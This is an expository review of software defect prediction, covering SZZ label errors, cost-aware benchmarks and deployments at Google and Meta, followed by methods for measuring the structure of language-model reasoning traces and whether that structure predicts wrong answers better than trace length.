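### Has the gap closed?

By 2019, the performance gap between cross-project and local models had not closed. Cross-project models sometimes matched local ones, but no method did so reliably, and simple baselines remained hard to beat. These studies all fitted classifiers to metrics, so they don't show how well predictors based on large language models transfer.

A language model that reads the code could avoid some of the problems. It doesn't need a complexity cut-off, so it matters less that one project's files score twice as high as another's. It might also identify tool-generated files. But it would still need a rough estimate of how common defects are in the new project to produce sensible probabilities.

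Testing a language model on a new project is also hard because its training data may already include a public project's code, bug reports and fixes, even if nobody trained it to predict defects there. A fair test would use code and defects from after the training data ends, and compare the model with a size ranking and with a predictor trained on the project's own history.

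## Are the defect labels sound, and do the predictions save effort?

Defect labels are often wrong, and there is little evidence that predictions based on them save programmers effort. Most of the studies described so far took their lists of defective modules from bug reports and version histories, because checking millions of lines by hand would take too long. If these lists are wrong, a predictor can score well by reproducing their mistakes.

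### From bug report to label

Researchers usually make defect labels with SZZ, an algorithm named after its three inventors. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) found in *Issues with SZZ* that eight of the 15 public data sets for defect prediction relied on it.

Suppose a programmer saves an edit with the message "Fix bug 1391". SZZ looks for issue 1391 in the project's bug tracker and checks whether the details match, for example whether the issue is listed as fixed and assigned to the same programmer. If enough details match, SZZ treats the edit as a bug fix. For each line that the fix changed or deleted, it then finds the earlier edit that last changed it. If that earlier edit came before the bug report, SZZ labels it as the cause of the bug.

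Predictors of risky changes learn from the edits blamed for bugs. Data sets about whole files usually don't trace bugs back to edits. They mark the files changed in a fix as defective in a given release if someone reported the bug within six months of that release. Herbold and colleagues found no empirical basis in the literature for the six-month window.

Every step can go wrong. In the Apache Nutch project, a core developer once filed issue number 1 as a test of the tracker, so SZZ treats that developer's edits as bug fixes whenever their messages contain the number 1. Real fixes also include unrelated work. In a manual check cited by Herbold and colleagues, Mills and colleagues found that 64% of the file changes in bug-fixing edits were not part of the fix. Many of those changes only added code, which SZZ ignores when it traces lines, but about a third of all the file changes, mostly edits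 to tests, would still produce false labels.

Tracing a bug to the edit that introduced it is harder still. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues checked 86 bugs in two projects and found that the SZZ algorithm identified about 70% of the edits that had introduced them, but only 24% of the edits it flagged had introduced a bug. The 24% somewhat understates SZZ's precision, because they counted only the first edit that contributed to each bug.

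### Bug reports that were not about bugs

SZZ also assumes that a report filed as a bug describes one. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) tested this assumption on 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects. Herzig read all the reports and sorted them by the work programmers did in response. Without seeing Herzig's new categories, Just reclassified the 3,093 that seemed misfiled, and the two settled their 340 disagreements together. The review took 725 hours.

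Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as requests for improvements or new features, documentation corrections, or test changes. The table shows how this affected the labels.

| Project | Bug reports that were not bugs | "Defective" files with no real bug | Files wrongly in the 10% with most bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPClient | 37% | 70% | 20% |
| Jackrabbit | 25% | 43% | 40% |
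| Lucene-Java | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| Rhino | 41% | 32% | 16% |
| Tomcat5 | 39% | 21% | 21% |

On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. In four of the five projects, at most 1% of the files with no reported bug turned out to have one, but the share was higher in Tomcat5.

These figures depend on what counts as a bug. For example, someone reported that Jackrabbit could use far too much memory when fetching data from an Oracle database. Herzig and colleagues classified this as a request for improvement because the program did what it was meant to do, only inefficiently, but a user whose server had run out of memory might call it a bug.

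Herbold and colleagues found even more misfiled reports in 38 Apache projects, where about 43% of the reports filed as bugs were not about bugs. About a quarter of the links that SZZ made between edits and bugs were also wrong. With both errors combined, only about half of the edits SZZ identified as bug fixes were real fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones.

The six-month rule made the file labels worse. For every file it correctly marked as defective, it missed two defective files and wrongly marked one or two clean ones. (The paper's abstract gives one and its list of findings gives two.) If we scored these labels as a predictor, they would have a recall of about 0.33 and a precision between 0.33 and 0.50, both below the 0.75 that Zimmermann required for a successful prediction.

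### Do wrong labels favour busy files?

These errors are probably more common in files that change often, whereas random errors would mostly add noise. A file can only get a false label if somebody edits it. Suppose SZZ misclassifies 5% of edits as bug fixes. A file with no defects then has a 64% chance of getting at least one false label if programmers edit it 20 times, but only a 10% chance if they edit it twice. Long files tend to get more edits, so they would also get more false labels.

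Files that were edited often tend to keep being edited often, so a predictor that counts past edits could seem to find defects in sound code. Herzig and colleagues warn that models built on mislabeled data may predict changes instead of defects. This could explain part of the advantage of process metrics over code metrics. Using their corrected labels, Herbold and colleagues found that adding change history and other features to code metrics did not significantly increase the estimated cost savings. But the earlier comparisons mostly used AUROC, so the different result may come from the different score.

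*A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) describes another bias, in which the fixes researchers can link to a bug report come disproportionately from experienced developers. A model trained on linked bugs is therefore biased towards the way those developers work.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels harm a predictor's training. According to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022), Fan and colleagues found that errors from the basic version of SZZ did not considerably reduce accuracy, but errors from one variant did. Tantithamthavorn's group studied only misfiled reports and found that these typically reduced recall by 32% to 44%.

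Wrong labels in the test data are more worrying, because they change the score even if the predictor stays the same. Herbold and colleagues found that these errors can alter results significantly. In their example, 25 of 100 modules are defective but 50 are labelled defective, so a predictor that flags every module appears to have a precision of 0.50 when its real precision is 0.25.

### Counting the lines people have to read

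Even with perfect labels, precision and recall treat a 50-line file and a 5,000-line file as equal, although the second takes far longer to review. Effort-aware evaluation instead asks how many defects people would find for a given amount of reading. Take an invented project with 18 files, 10,000 lines and 20 defects:

| Files | Lines in each | Lines in total | Defects in total |
|---|---|---|---|
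| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 6 |

A predictor that ranks the largest files first looks better when we count files than when we count lines of code. The top three files, a sixth of the total, contain 40% of the defects and half of the code.

The team might instead have enough time to read 2,000 lines. If it starts with the largest file, it spends all its time on that file and can find three defects. If it starts with the smallest files, it can read all ten and find six. The better ranking therefore depends on whether we measure effort in files or lines. Lines aren't a perfect measure either, since a reviewer who opens ten unrelated files has to work out what each one is for.

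### Twenty-six methods scored on cost

Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, applied this kind of test to 26 methods for predicting defects in other projects. The data came from 67 software products in two collections, Jureczko (62 products) and AEEEM (5). Herbold used three measures. One was a cost formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{FP + 15\,FN}{N}$$

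FP is again the number of false alarms, FN is now the number of missed defects rather than missed modules, and N is the total number of cases. The 15 is the low end of published estimates that a defect found after release costs 15 to 50 times as much as the extra review. Another measure was the share of defects found by reading the top-ranked 20% of the code, and the last measure averaged that share over all possible amounts of code read.

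Treating every module as defective scored best overall, with 0.994 on a combined scale where 1 means that nothing ranked significantly higher on any measure. The next two methods, from Canfora and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, scored 0.969 and 0.888. The table gives averages for the Jureczko and AEEEM data sets, in that order.

| | Cost (lower is better) | Defects found in 20% of the code |
|---|---|---|
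| Treat everything as defective | 0.53, 0.72 | 34%, 32% |
| Canfora and colleagues | 0.55, 0.76 | 33%, 32% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.30, 0.82 | 27%, 31% |
| Flag at random | 3.84, 2.48 | 26%, 25% |

Canfora and colleagues' method did best when Herbold set it to aim for 100% recall, which makes it nearly the same as flagging everything.

The cost formula strongly favours flagging everything, because it weights a miss 15 times as heavily as a false alarm. The example predictor from the first section had 10 false alarms and 5 misses among 100 cases, so its cost is (10 + 75) / 100 = 0.85. Flagging all 100 would give 80 false alarms and no misses, for a cost of 0.80. Skipping a module lowers the cost only if its chance of being defective is below 1 in 16. Of the 75 modules the example predictor passed, 5 were defective, or 1 in 15, which is just above that threshold. In Herbold's data, 34% of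 the classes in Jureczko and 17% of those in AEEEM were defective, so a predictor would need to find classes much safer than average before skipping any of them lowered the cost.

The formula also assumes that every class takes equal effort to review and that reviewers find every defect in what they read. The result is of little help to a team that can't review everything.

The result for a fixed reading budget is more useful, but the winning policy there is really to read the smallest files first. Treating everything as defective gives every module the same score, and Herbold broke the tie by putting the smallest modules first. Nine of the 26 methods tied with this policy for the top rank. All nine used a classifier that gave nearly every module the same label, so they also mostly ranked small files first. This fits the earlier finding that ranking by size rivals most cross-project models.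 Wrong labels may also help the smallest-first policy. If a bug fix also tidies ten small files, the data may count each of them as defective, and the policy is credited with finding them after very little reading.

Herbold also compared this ranking of methods with one based on four common scores, including AUROC and F1, and found almost no correlation (−0.047). Only six of the 26 methods were evaluated for cost or effort when they were first published, so most of this research had been optimising for measures that are poor indicators of savings. Herbold suspects that the rankings would agree more if the predictors were better. The benchmark left out models trained on a project's own defects, so it doesn't show whether those would save effort.

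### The trial at Google

All these evaluations assume that a programmer who sees a warning will do something useful with it. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) tested this at Google in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* They first showed volunteer developers lists of files from competing algorithms. One algorithm ranked files by how many bugs programmers had already fixed in them. Two were versions of FixCache, which keeps a running list of files likely to have bugs. One version favoured newer files and the other older ones.

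Peters (2013), in a review of the same title, lists three things the developers wanted from a predictor: warnings they could act on, the reason a file was flagged, and a focus on files that were causing trouble now. Lewis and colleagues therefore adapted the simple ranking to give recent fixes more weight. The tool flagged the top 10% of files and showed a warning to anyone reviewing a change to one of them, as Google's engineers explained in *What's the problem?* (2011).

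Lewis and colleagues deployed the tool across the company, compared developers' behaviour before and after, and found "no identifiable change". They attributed this to the one request the tool didn't meet, which was for warnings that developers could act on. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes a fuller explanation from the person who wrote Google's announcement. The warning did not show where in the file the problem was, and fixing the problem did not remove the warning, because the tool still took the file's history into account. Google also had other tools that pointed to specific mistakes, and the new warnings risked drawing attention away from them. The company eventually switched the predictor off.

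The trial doesn't show that the predictions were wrong. Developers sometimes already knew that a flagged file was troublesome, and some teams used the reports to choose code to reorganise. The announcement describes automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, as more promising. Boyter also points out that label errors would have affected the tool. A team's files look bug-prone if it records new features as bug fixes, and may escape the list if it keeps poor records.

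### A more successful deployment at Meta

A 2026 trial at Meta paired warnings about risky code changes with an extra reviewer. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 changes over five weeks, all from the 5% that Meta's predictor rated riskiest. They randomly assigned about half to ordinary review. The rest automatically got an extra reviewer, chosen partly for recent work on the same files. Programmers who tried to merge a change without resolving the warning saw a prompt for a reason, but could still go ahead.

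With the new process, 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold, and programmers abandoned 13% more of them. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, while the time from publishing a change to closing it rose by only 0.45%.

These outcomes are only indirect evidence of fewer defects. An extra reviewer would probably write more comments on any change, risky or not. The lower risk scores came from the same predictor that had flagged the changes, so they may partly reflect programmers learning how to get lower scores. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't report whether the new process reduced failures after release. They also didn't try adding reviewers to randomly chosen changes, which would have shown how much the predictions contributed.

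Meta's predictor also differs greatly from those in the cost benchmark. It is a language model that Meta trained on its own past code changes, and it reads the code along with the programmer's description and test plan. The trial therefore supports acting on risk predictions during review, but it does not directly support predictions based on structural metrics.

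## How is the structure of a model's reasoning measured?

Researchers measure the structure of a model's reasoning by dividing its trace into steps, linking the steps into a tree or graph, and computing numbers such as depth and branching. In most methods, another language model draws the links, so the graph is a matter of judgement. For maths problems with known answers, though, a program can usually check the final answer. The situation is nearly the reverse in defect prediction, where programs compute the metrics exactly but the labels are unreliable.

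### A nine-step trace

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. This invented trace reaches the right answer, 33, after a mistake.

| Step | Text | Earlier steps it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. | None |
| 2 | 25 of them are divisible by 4. | 1 |
| 3 | Now 6: there are 16. | 1 |
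| 4 | A number divisible by both is a multiple of 24, and there are 4 of those. | 1 |
| 5 | So the count is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Wait, 12 is divisible by both, so I need multiples of 12. There are 8. | 1 |
| 7 | So the count is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | 2, 3, 6 |
| 8 | Let me verify. Each block of 12 numbers has four, so 1 to 96 has 32, and 100 makes 33 again. | 1, 7 |
| 9 | The answer is 33. | 7, 8 |

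Each number in the last column is a link in the reasoning graph, which has 14 links in total. The common metrics follow from it:

| Metric | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, by the longest chain | 4 | 1 → 2 → 7 → 8 → 9 |
| Depth, by the shortest chain | 2 | 1 → 8 → 9 |
| Average branching | 1.6 | 14 links leaving 9 steps |
| Highest in-degree (links into one step) | 3 | Steps 5 and 7 |
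| Failed-step fraction | 0.22 | Steps 4 and 5, out of 9 |

Steps 4 and 5 count as failed because the model abandoned them when it identified the mistake. If it had stopped at the wrong answer, 37, the failed-step fraction would be 0 because it would have abandoned no steps.

### A graph with the failed steps marked

Feng and colleagues get this kind of graph with a single request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They give it the trace and ask for a diagram in Graphviz, a plain-text format for graphs. The prompt asks for one node per distinct step, with successful steps in blue and failed attempts in pink. The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes that are pink.

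Under the prompt's rules, Claude should link two steps only if the later one uses information from the earlier one, and should branch a new attempt from the point where the failed one began, not from the dead end. These rules conflict in the example. Step 6 begins a new attempt, so it should branch from step 1, but it also corrects step 4 and so arguably uses information from it.

The choice affects some metrics more than others. Feng and colleagues also compute the share of steps that lie on some path from the problem to the answer. In the graph above, 7 of the 9 steps do, and the other two are the failed steps. If Claude links step 4 to step 6, the share rises to 8 of 9, because step 4 now leads to the answer. The failed-step fraction stays the same as long as Claude still colours step 4 pink.

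### Trees

Jiang and colleagues use a longer procedure called LCoT2Tree, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 does most of the work:

1. The model condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its essential steps, leaving out mistakes and repeated checks. For the example, the sketch might be: count the multiples of 4, count the multiples of 6, count the multiples of 12, combine the counts.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" wherever it finds a marker such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify". This gives three thoughts in the example: steps 1 to 5, steps 6 and 7, and steps 8 and 9.
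3. The model matches each thought to one or more sketch steps. The first thought covers all four sketch steps, since the prompt allows a match when the calculation is the same but the numbers differ. The second covers sketch steps 3 and 4, and the third covers sketch step 4.
4. The model labels how each thought relates to the one before it, as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. Here the second thought backtracks and the third verifies.
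5. A program builds the tree, with one node for each sketch step that a thought covers. If a thought starts further along the sketch than the latest node, it extends the current branch. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node one sketch step earlier and starts a new branch there.

The first thought becomes a chain of four nodes. The second starts at sketch step 3, so the program returns to the node for sketch step 2 and adds a branch of two nodes. For the third, it adds one node as a sibling of the last node in that branch. The tree has seven nodes and a depth of 4.

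Each node is placed using a summary that leaves out the mistakes, so its depth shows how far along the eventual solution a thought was, not how many deductions came before it. Repeated work appears as several nodes at the same depth. The classifier also receives the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had used by each node, so its input reflects length as well as shape.

*Playing Psychic*, by Fang, He and colleagues (2026), uses another kind of tree for traces about programming tasks. A language model attaches each segment, in order, to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. In the example, steps 2, 3 and 4 might continue step 1, and step 5 would continue step 4. Step 6 would contrast with step 4, steps 7 and 8 would each continue the step before, and step 9 would rephrase step 7.

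In this tree, the right answer descends from the abandoned step 4, while in the earlier graph nothing descends from that step. Both are reasonable drawings of the same text. Fang and colleagues link a correction to what it corrects, while Feng and colleagues try to link each step to the information it builds on.

Fang and colleagues' classifier is only partly structural. It combines depth, branching and similar metrics, computed from the tree, with features of the text, such as the trace's length, the variety of its vocabulary, and the number of segments devoted to planning, analysing code or working through a program by hand.

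Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so the tree's highest in-degree is always 1. Step 7 depends on the results of steps 2, 3 and 6, but a tree can record only one of those links.

### Typed links and merged repeats

Banfi and colleagues built CoT2Graph partly to avoid this limit. A program first cuts the trace at marker words and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters with the next one. The program would merge most of the nine steps in the example, so we assume each is longer than shown.

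A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then examines every pair of steps and chooses one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inference | The later step follows directly from the earlier one |
| Background | The earlier step supplies facts or assumptions that the later one uses |
| Observation | The later step comments on the earlier one |
| Meta-reflection | The later step plans or checks the reasoning |
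| Repetition | Both steps make the same point |
| None | The steps have no meaningful relation |

It also rates the strength of each link from 0 to 10. A trace with nine steps has 36 pairs of steps, and a trace with 62 steps, about the average in one of the data sets, has 1,891. Labelling took 2.3 minutes per trace on one consumer graphics card.

Finally, a program merges steps that repeat each other. In the example, steps 7 and 9 both give 33 as the count, so they become one node. Step 8 uses step 7 and leads to step 9, so the merge turns the check into a loop, with links running both ways between step 8 and the combined node. Neither a tree nor the original graph can contain a loop. The combined node has four incoming links, from steps 2, 3, 6 and 8, so the highest in-degree rises from 3 to 4.

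The table compares the four methods on the example, assuming that each finds the links described above.

| Method | Nodes | Depth | Highest in-degree | Most links out of one node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 9 | 2 (shortest chain) | 3 | 5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7 | 4 (sketch steps) | 1 | 2 |
| Fang and colleagues | 9 | 4 (longest chain) | 1 | 3 |
| Banfi and colleagues | 8 | No longest chain, because of the loop | 4 | 5 |

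Two papers that report a link between depth and errors may use different definitions of depth, and so describe different quantities. Definitions of coupling in code also vary, but once programmers agree on one, they can compute coupling exactly.

### Claims that a program can check

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) study logic puzzles, in which a program can check much of the reasoning as well as the answer. Most of their analysis uses Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid. They turn each reasoning trace into a graph in which each node is a single claim, such as what a cell contains. They extract the claims using fixed patterns and a language model, GPT-5.2. A smaller model then searches for a puzzle rule that derives each claim from earlier ones. If it finds none, the claim counts as stated without derivation.

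The puzzle program then checks the claims against the clues and the solution. It skips claims about a partly filled grid, which averaged less than 15% of the total for every model and puzzle size. In the counting example, a similar program could confirm that 25 numbers are divisible by 4 and reject the claim about multiples of 24. The other text-based methods have no such check. But the program checks only the claims, and a language model still decides how they are linked.

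Berdoz and colleagues also define a "reasoning flow efficiency", which measures how concentrated the reasoning is. Imagine one unit of water poured into the graph, shared equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the water splits equally among the claims that use it, and it drains away at claims that nothing uses. The entropy H measures how evenly the flow is spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v \qquad \eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

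Here p_v is claim v's share of the total flow, |V| is the number of claims in the graph, and |C*| is the smallest number of claims that can state the solution. The efficiency η is designed to range from 0, when the flow is spread evenly over every claim, to 1, when the flow is as concentrated as it would be in a bare statement of the solution.

In the nine-step graph, all the water, one unit, starts at step 1. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 each get 0.2 units, steps 5, 7 and 8 each get 0.4, and step 9 gets 0.6. The nine amounts add up to 3.6. H is then 2.03, and log 9 is 2.20. Because the solution is a single claim, η is (2.20 − 2.03) / 2.20, or about 0.08.

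Deleting the two steps of the wrong turn lowers the failed-step fraction from 0.22 to 0 but leaves η at about 0.08, because the entropy and the maximum entropy fall by about the same amount. So η does not measure wasted steps, at least in a graph this small. In the puzzle traces, however, η tended to be higher when more of the graph supported the solution, with a correlation of 0.55.

### The computation behind each step

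Zhao and colleagues measure attribution graphs, each of which represents the computation that produced one step of a trace, rather than the text that the methods above describe. The nine-step trace would therefore give nine graphs. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, because the searching and backtracking of reasoning models could obscure the computation in each step.

Researchers first replace part of each layer of the model with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce nearly the same output using only a few active features out of a large set. People can often tell what such a feature represents, for example multiplication. An algorithm then works backwards from the model's output to find which features and input tokens influenced it. These become the nodes of a graph, and each link is weighted by the strength of the influence. The researchers keep only the most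 influential parts, for example those that account for 80% of the total influence.

A classifier receives each graph as a list of numbers. Some describe the graph's shape, such as its density and whether a few nodes act as hubs. Others describe how active the features are and which layers they are in. The list also includes the probability and entropy of the model's output, which measure how certain the model was rather than the graph's structure.

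In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied by 7 before adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the warning to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the error. It is weaker evidence about the metrics of the graph's shape, because the researchers changed one feature's activity and not the graph's density or hubs.

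Attribution graphs don't require another model to interpret the text, but they have other sources of error. They describe the modified model, so they can be misleading wherever a transcoder doesn't match the part it replaced. Pruning removes weaker influences that may matter together. A classifier of single steps also needs labels showing which steps are wrong, and a correct final answer doesn't provide them. For school maths problems, Zhao and colleagues got these labels from a larger language model and manually reviewed a substantial share of them.

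### How reliable are the graphs?

Small differences in how a program divides a trace can change the metrics. If the program treats steps 4 and 5 of the example as one step, the failed-step fraction is 1 out of 8, or 0.13. If it splits step 5 into a sum and a conclusion, the fraction is 3 out of 10, or 0.30.

Banfi and colleagues tested their program on 545 traces from a small DeepSeek model answering science questions. It agreed with GPT-5 Mini, a language model from OpenAI, on 91.5% of steps. At that rate, a 62-step trace has about five steps with disputed boundaries. In nearly all of these, GPT-5 Mini would have made an extra cut. The agreement rate may overstate the program's accuracy, because the researchers had also used GPT-5 Mini to help choose the marker words. They also tried several ways of dividing traces by meaning, but none gave stable enough boundaries.

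The marker words also depend on which model wrote the trace. Banfi and colleagues made a separate list for each model. Jiang and colleagues use one list for DeepSeek and QwQ models and a longer one for Seed and Grok models. The longer list includes "Now", so it would divide the example into four thoughts instead of three, although the tree would keep its shape. If a new model uses different phrases, the program may miss transitions and count too few steps. Cyclomatic complexity also needs a different parser for each programming language, but each language has a formal grammar.

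Banfi and colleagues tested the links by comparing Llama's labels with the majority vote of two people, one of them an author, and a Claude model. The labels agreed for 85.3% of 95 pairs of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Llama's labels matched each person's about as often as the two people's labels matched each other, so some of the disagreement probably comes from vague categories.

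All 95 pairs came from three traces, too few to show how well the labelling works on other kinds of reasoning. The researchers also chose similar numbers of pairs for most labels, so the 85.3% doesn't measure the accuracy of a whole graph. Of the 19 pairs that Llama labelled unrelated, 3 were linked in the reference labels. If Llama labels 90% of the 1,891 pairs in a 62-step trace unrelated and is wrong about 3 in 19 of those, the graph contains about 190 links and is missing about 270. Because the sample had only 19 such pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%, so such a graph could be missing from about 30% to nearly 80% of its links.

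Repetition is the least tested label, because Llama had assigned it to only one of the 95 pairs. But a false repetition label does more damage than most other mistakes, because it merges two unrelated steps and all their links. If each step already belongs to a group of repeats, the label merges both groups.

Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of their derivations by hand and found 75.5% fully correct. If errors were independent, a chain of four derivations would be entirely correct about a third of the time. Most errors were missing premises, which lower a claim's in-degree but don't necessarily change the graph's depth.

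They also used six language models to build graphs from the same traces. In their table, average efficiency ranges from about 0.15 with GPT-5.2 to 0.22 with GPT-OSS, which doesn't support their report that it varied by only 1.9%. For traces written by Qwen3, efficiency is 0.15 when GPT-5.2 builds the graphs and 0.29 when Qwen3 does. Some comparisons are more stable than the values, since DeepSeek's traces had the lowest efficiency whichever model built the graphs.

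Changing the convention for building the graph can affect efficiency even more. With GPT-5.2 as the extractor, DeepSeek's efficiency was 0.84 in one table and 0.14 in another that left out solution claims a program had extracted by fixed patterns. An efficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers built the graph.

Feng and colleagues report that every graph Claude wrote was valid Graphviz code, which means only that the files had no syntax errors. They also report 90% agreement with human labels, but for a different model, which judged whether passages made progress or reviewed earlier work. That figure doesn't measure how reliably Claude marks failed steps.

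Random errors in a metric weaken its measured association with wrong answers. If a quarter of the variance in a metric is noise from building the graph, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.43. Length has almost no such noise, because a program can count characters exactly. Comparisons with length therefore somewhat understate how strongly structure is associated with wrong answers.

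Systematic errors can instead make structure look like a better predictor than it is. Claude processes the whole trace before it draws the graph, so it may detect a mistake and mark the surrounding steps as failed. The failed-step fraction would then partly measure Claude's assessment of whether the reasoning is correct, rather than the structure of the reasoning. Feng and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because Claude is never given the correct answer and was the weakest at maths of the models they compared in their selection test. They also note that a trace can have no failed steps even when Claude can identify its final answer as wrong. But being weak at maths may not prevent the problem, since a model can often detect a mistake in a solution that it couldn't have produced. A direct test would ask Claude whether each answer is right and then check whether the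 graph improves predictions based on that reply alone.

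## Does the structure of reasoning predict errors better than its length?

Structure usually predicts errors better than length does, but often by only a few percentage points. Much of that advantage seems to come from the content of the steps, which a language model reads to build the graph of the reasoning, and not from the graph's shape. Length is a strong baseline because wrong answers tend to follow long traces, and counting tokens takes very little compute.

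### How well does length do by itself?

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared length with 12 other scores that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. The comparison covered three reasoning models and four benchmarks, ranging from trivia to olympiad mathematics. Length had an average AUROC of 0.69. Only three of the 12 other scores did better, and the best reached 0.71.

They then sorted the answers into ten groups by length and measured AUROC within each group. Length's own AUROC fell to 0.52, as expected when the answers compared are about equally long. One score that requires five extra runs of the model fell from 0.70 to 0.60, so much of its apparent predictive power came from length. The best score fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. Feng, Jiang, Banfi and their colleagues don't report a length-matched test of this kind for reasoning graphs.

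Braun and colleagues also describe work by Devic and colleagues (2026), who found that length is a competitive signal of confidence in models trained to reason. Using length this way requires no training on labelled answers.

Length may seem to predict errors partly because of how answers are graded. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) showed that comparisons are distorted when the score and the grader share a length bias. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 20 in each group are wrong. Length then has an AUROC of 0.50 for predicting errors. If the grader also marks 20 of the 80 correct long answers as wrong, length appears to have an AUROC of 0.62. Frequently changed files can be falsely labeled as defective in a similar way.

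The risk is smaller in most of the studies below, because they use multiple-choice questions or answers that a program can check. But token limits can have the same effect, because a trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer is both long and wrong. Braun and colleagues excluded such traces.

### Hard questions make traces longer

Question difficulty likely confounds both length and structure as predictors of error. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 2,000 tokens each and gets 10 wrong, then answers 100 hard ones in about 8,000 tokens each and gets 50 wrong. Flagging the long traces would catch 50 of the 60 errors, even if length did not predict errors among attempts at the same question.

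*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two effects using published data on six reasoning models and people who attempted the same problems. On a set of visual puzzles, the models wrote longer traces for those that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. Traces ending in a wrong answer were about 2.2 times as long as those ending in a right one.

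Difficulty doesn't explain all of this. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, the models' failed traces were still longer than their successful ones, whereas people spent longer on the attempts that succeeded. On intuitive reasoning problems, correct model traces were about 28% shorter than incorrect ones for the same problem. A third task, on relations between things, gave the opposite result when Wang analysed the models alone, but each model made only five to eight errors on that task. Each model attempted each problem only once, so these comparisons are between different models rather than repeated attempts by one model.

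Length can also change a lot without much change in errors. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, trained two small models by rewarding correct answers and penalizing deviation from the length of the shortest correct attempt. On one set of olympiad problems, the larger model's average output fell from 7,762 tokens to 3,410, and its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.7%. On another set of mathematics problems, its average output fell from 5,034 tokens to 1,341, and its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.1%.

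If long traces were the main cause of errors, we would expect such large cuts in length to raise accuracy more. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A monitor that flagged traces above 5,000 tokens would flag far fewer after this training, although the model would make about as many mistakes.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Feng and colleagues removed difficulty from the comparison by having each of ten models attempt every question 16 times. They used 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average from both the metric and the result, then correlated what was left:

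$$r = \text{corr}\left(m_{qi} - \bar{m}_q,\; c_{qi} - \bar{c}_q\right)$$

Here m is the metric for attempt i at question q, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model gets a question right in 12 of its 16 attempts, each right attempt scores 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Questions that a model always or never gets right drop out, because they don't have both right and wrong attempts to compare.

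The study tested three main metrics: length in characters, the review ratio and the failed-step fraction. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work without advancing the solution. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled these passages.

Among traces answering the same question, longer ones were more often wrong for most models in both mathematics and science. Traces with a larger share of review were also more often wrong for most models, though less consistently in science. Claude 3.7 was the exception in mathematics, where its answers were more often right when it spent more of the trace on review. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent metric, with higher fractions associated with wrong answers for all ten models in both subjects.

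The correlations were clearest on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review. Feng and colleagues suggest that an easy question has many workable routes to the answer, so the route a model takes matters less.

This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between failed steps and errors. The link could still be weak, because even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant in samples this large. With 2,000 independent traces, for example, a correlation of 0.05 would be significant.

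Feng and colleagues argue that the failed-step fraction drives the effects of length and review, but their regressions include only one metric at a time, so they don't show that failed steps matter apart from length. Abandoned branches make a trace longer, so the failed-step fraction and length probably overlap. To separate them, Feng and colleagues would need to put both in the same model, as El Emam and colleagues did with class metrics and size.

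Given Claude's result, a monitor that counts review as a sign of error would rank Claude's mathematics answers in the wrong order, so its scoring would have to depend on which model wrote the trace.

### Do failed branches cause wrong answers?

Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether failed steps cause errors. In one, they sampled 64 attempts at each problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over choosing at random. It also raised every model's accuracy on the science questions. Choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least review (the most, for Claude), also helped most models, but usually less.

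If the gains on AIME are percentage points, they amount to 1.5 to 4 of the 30 problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 attempts, not the problems, so they don't show how much the gain might vary on a different set of 30.

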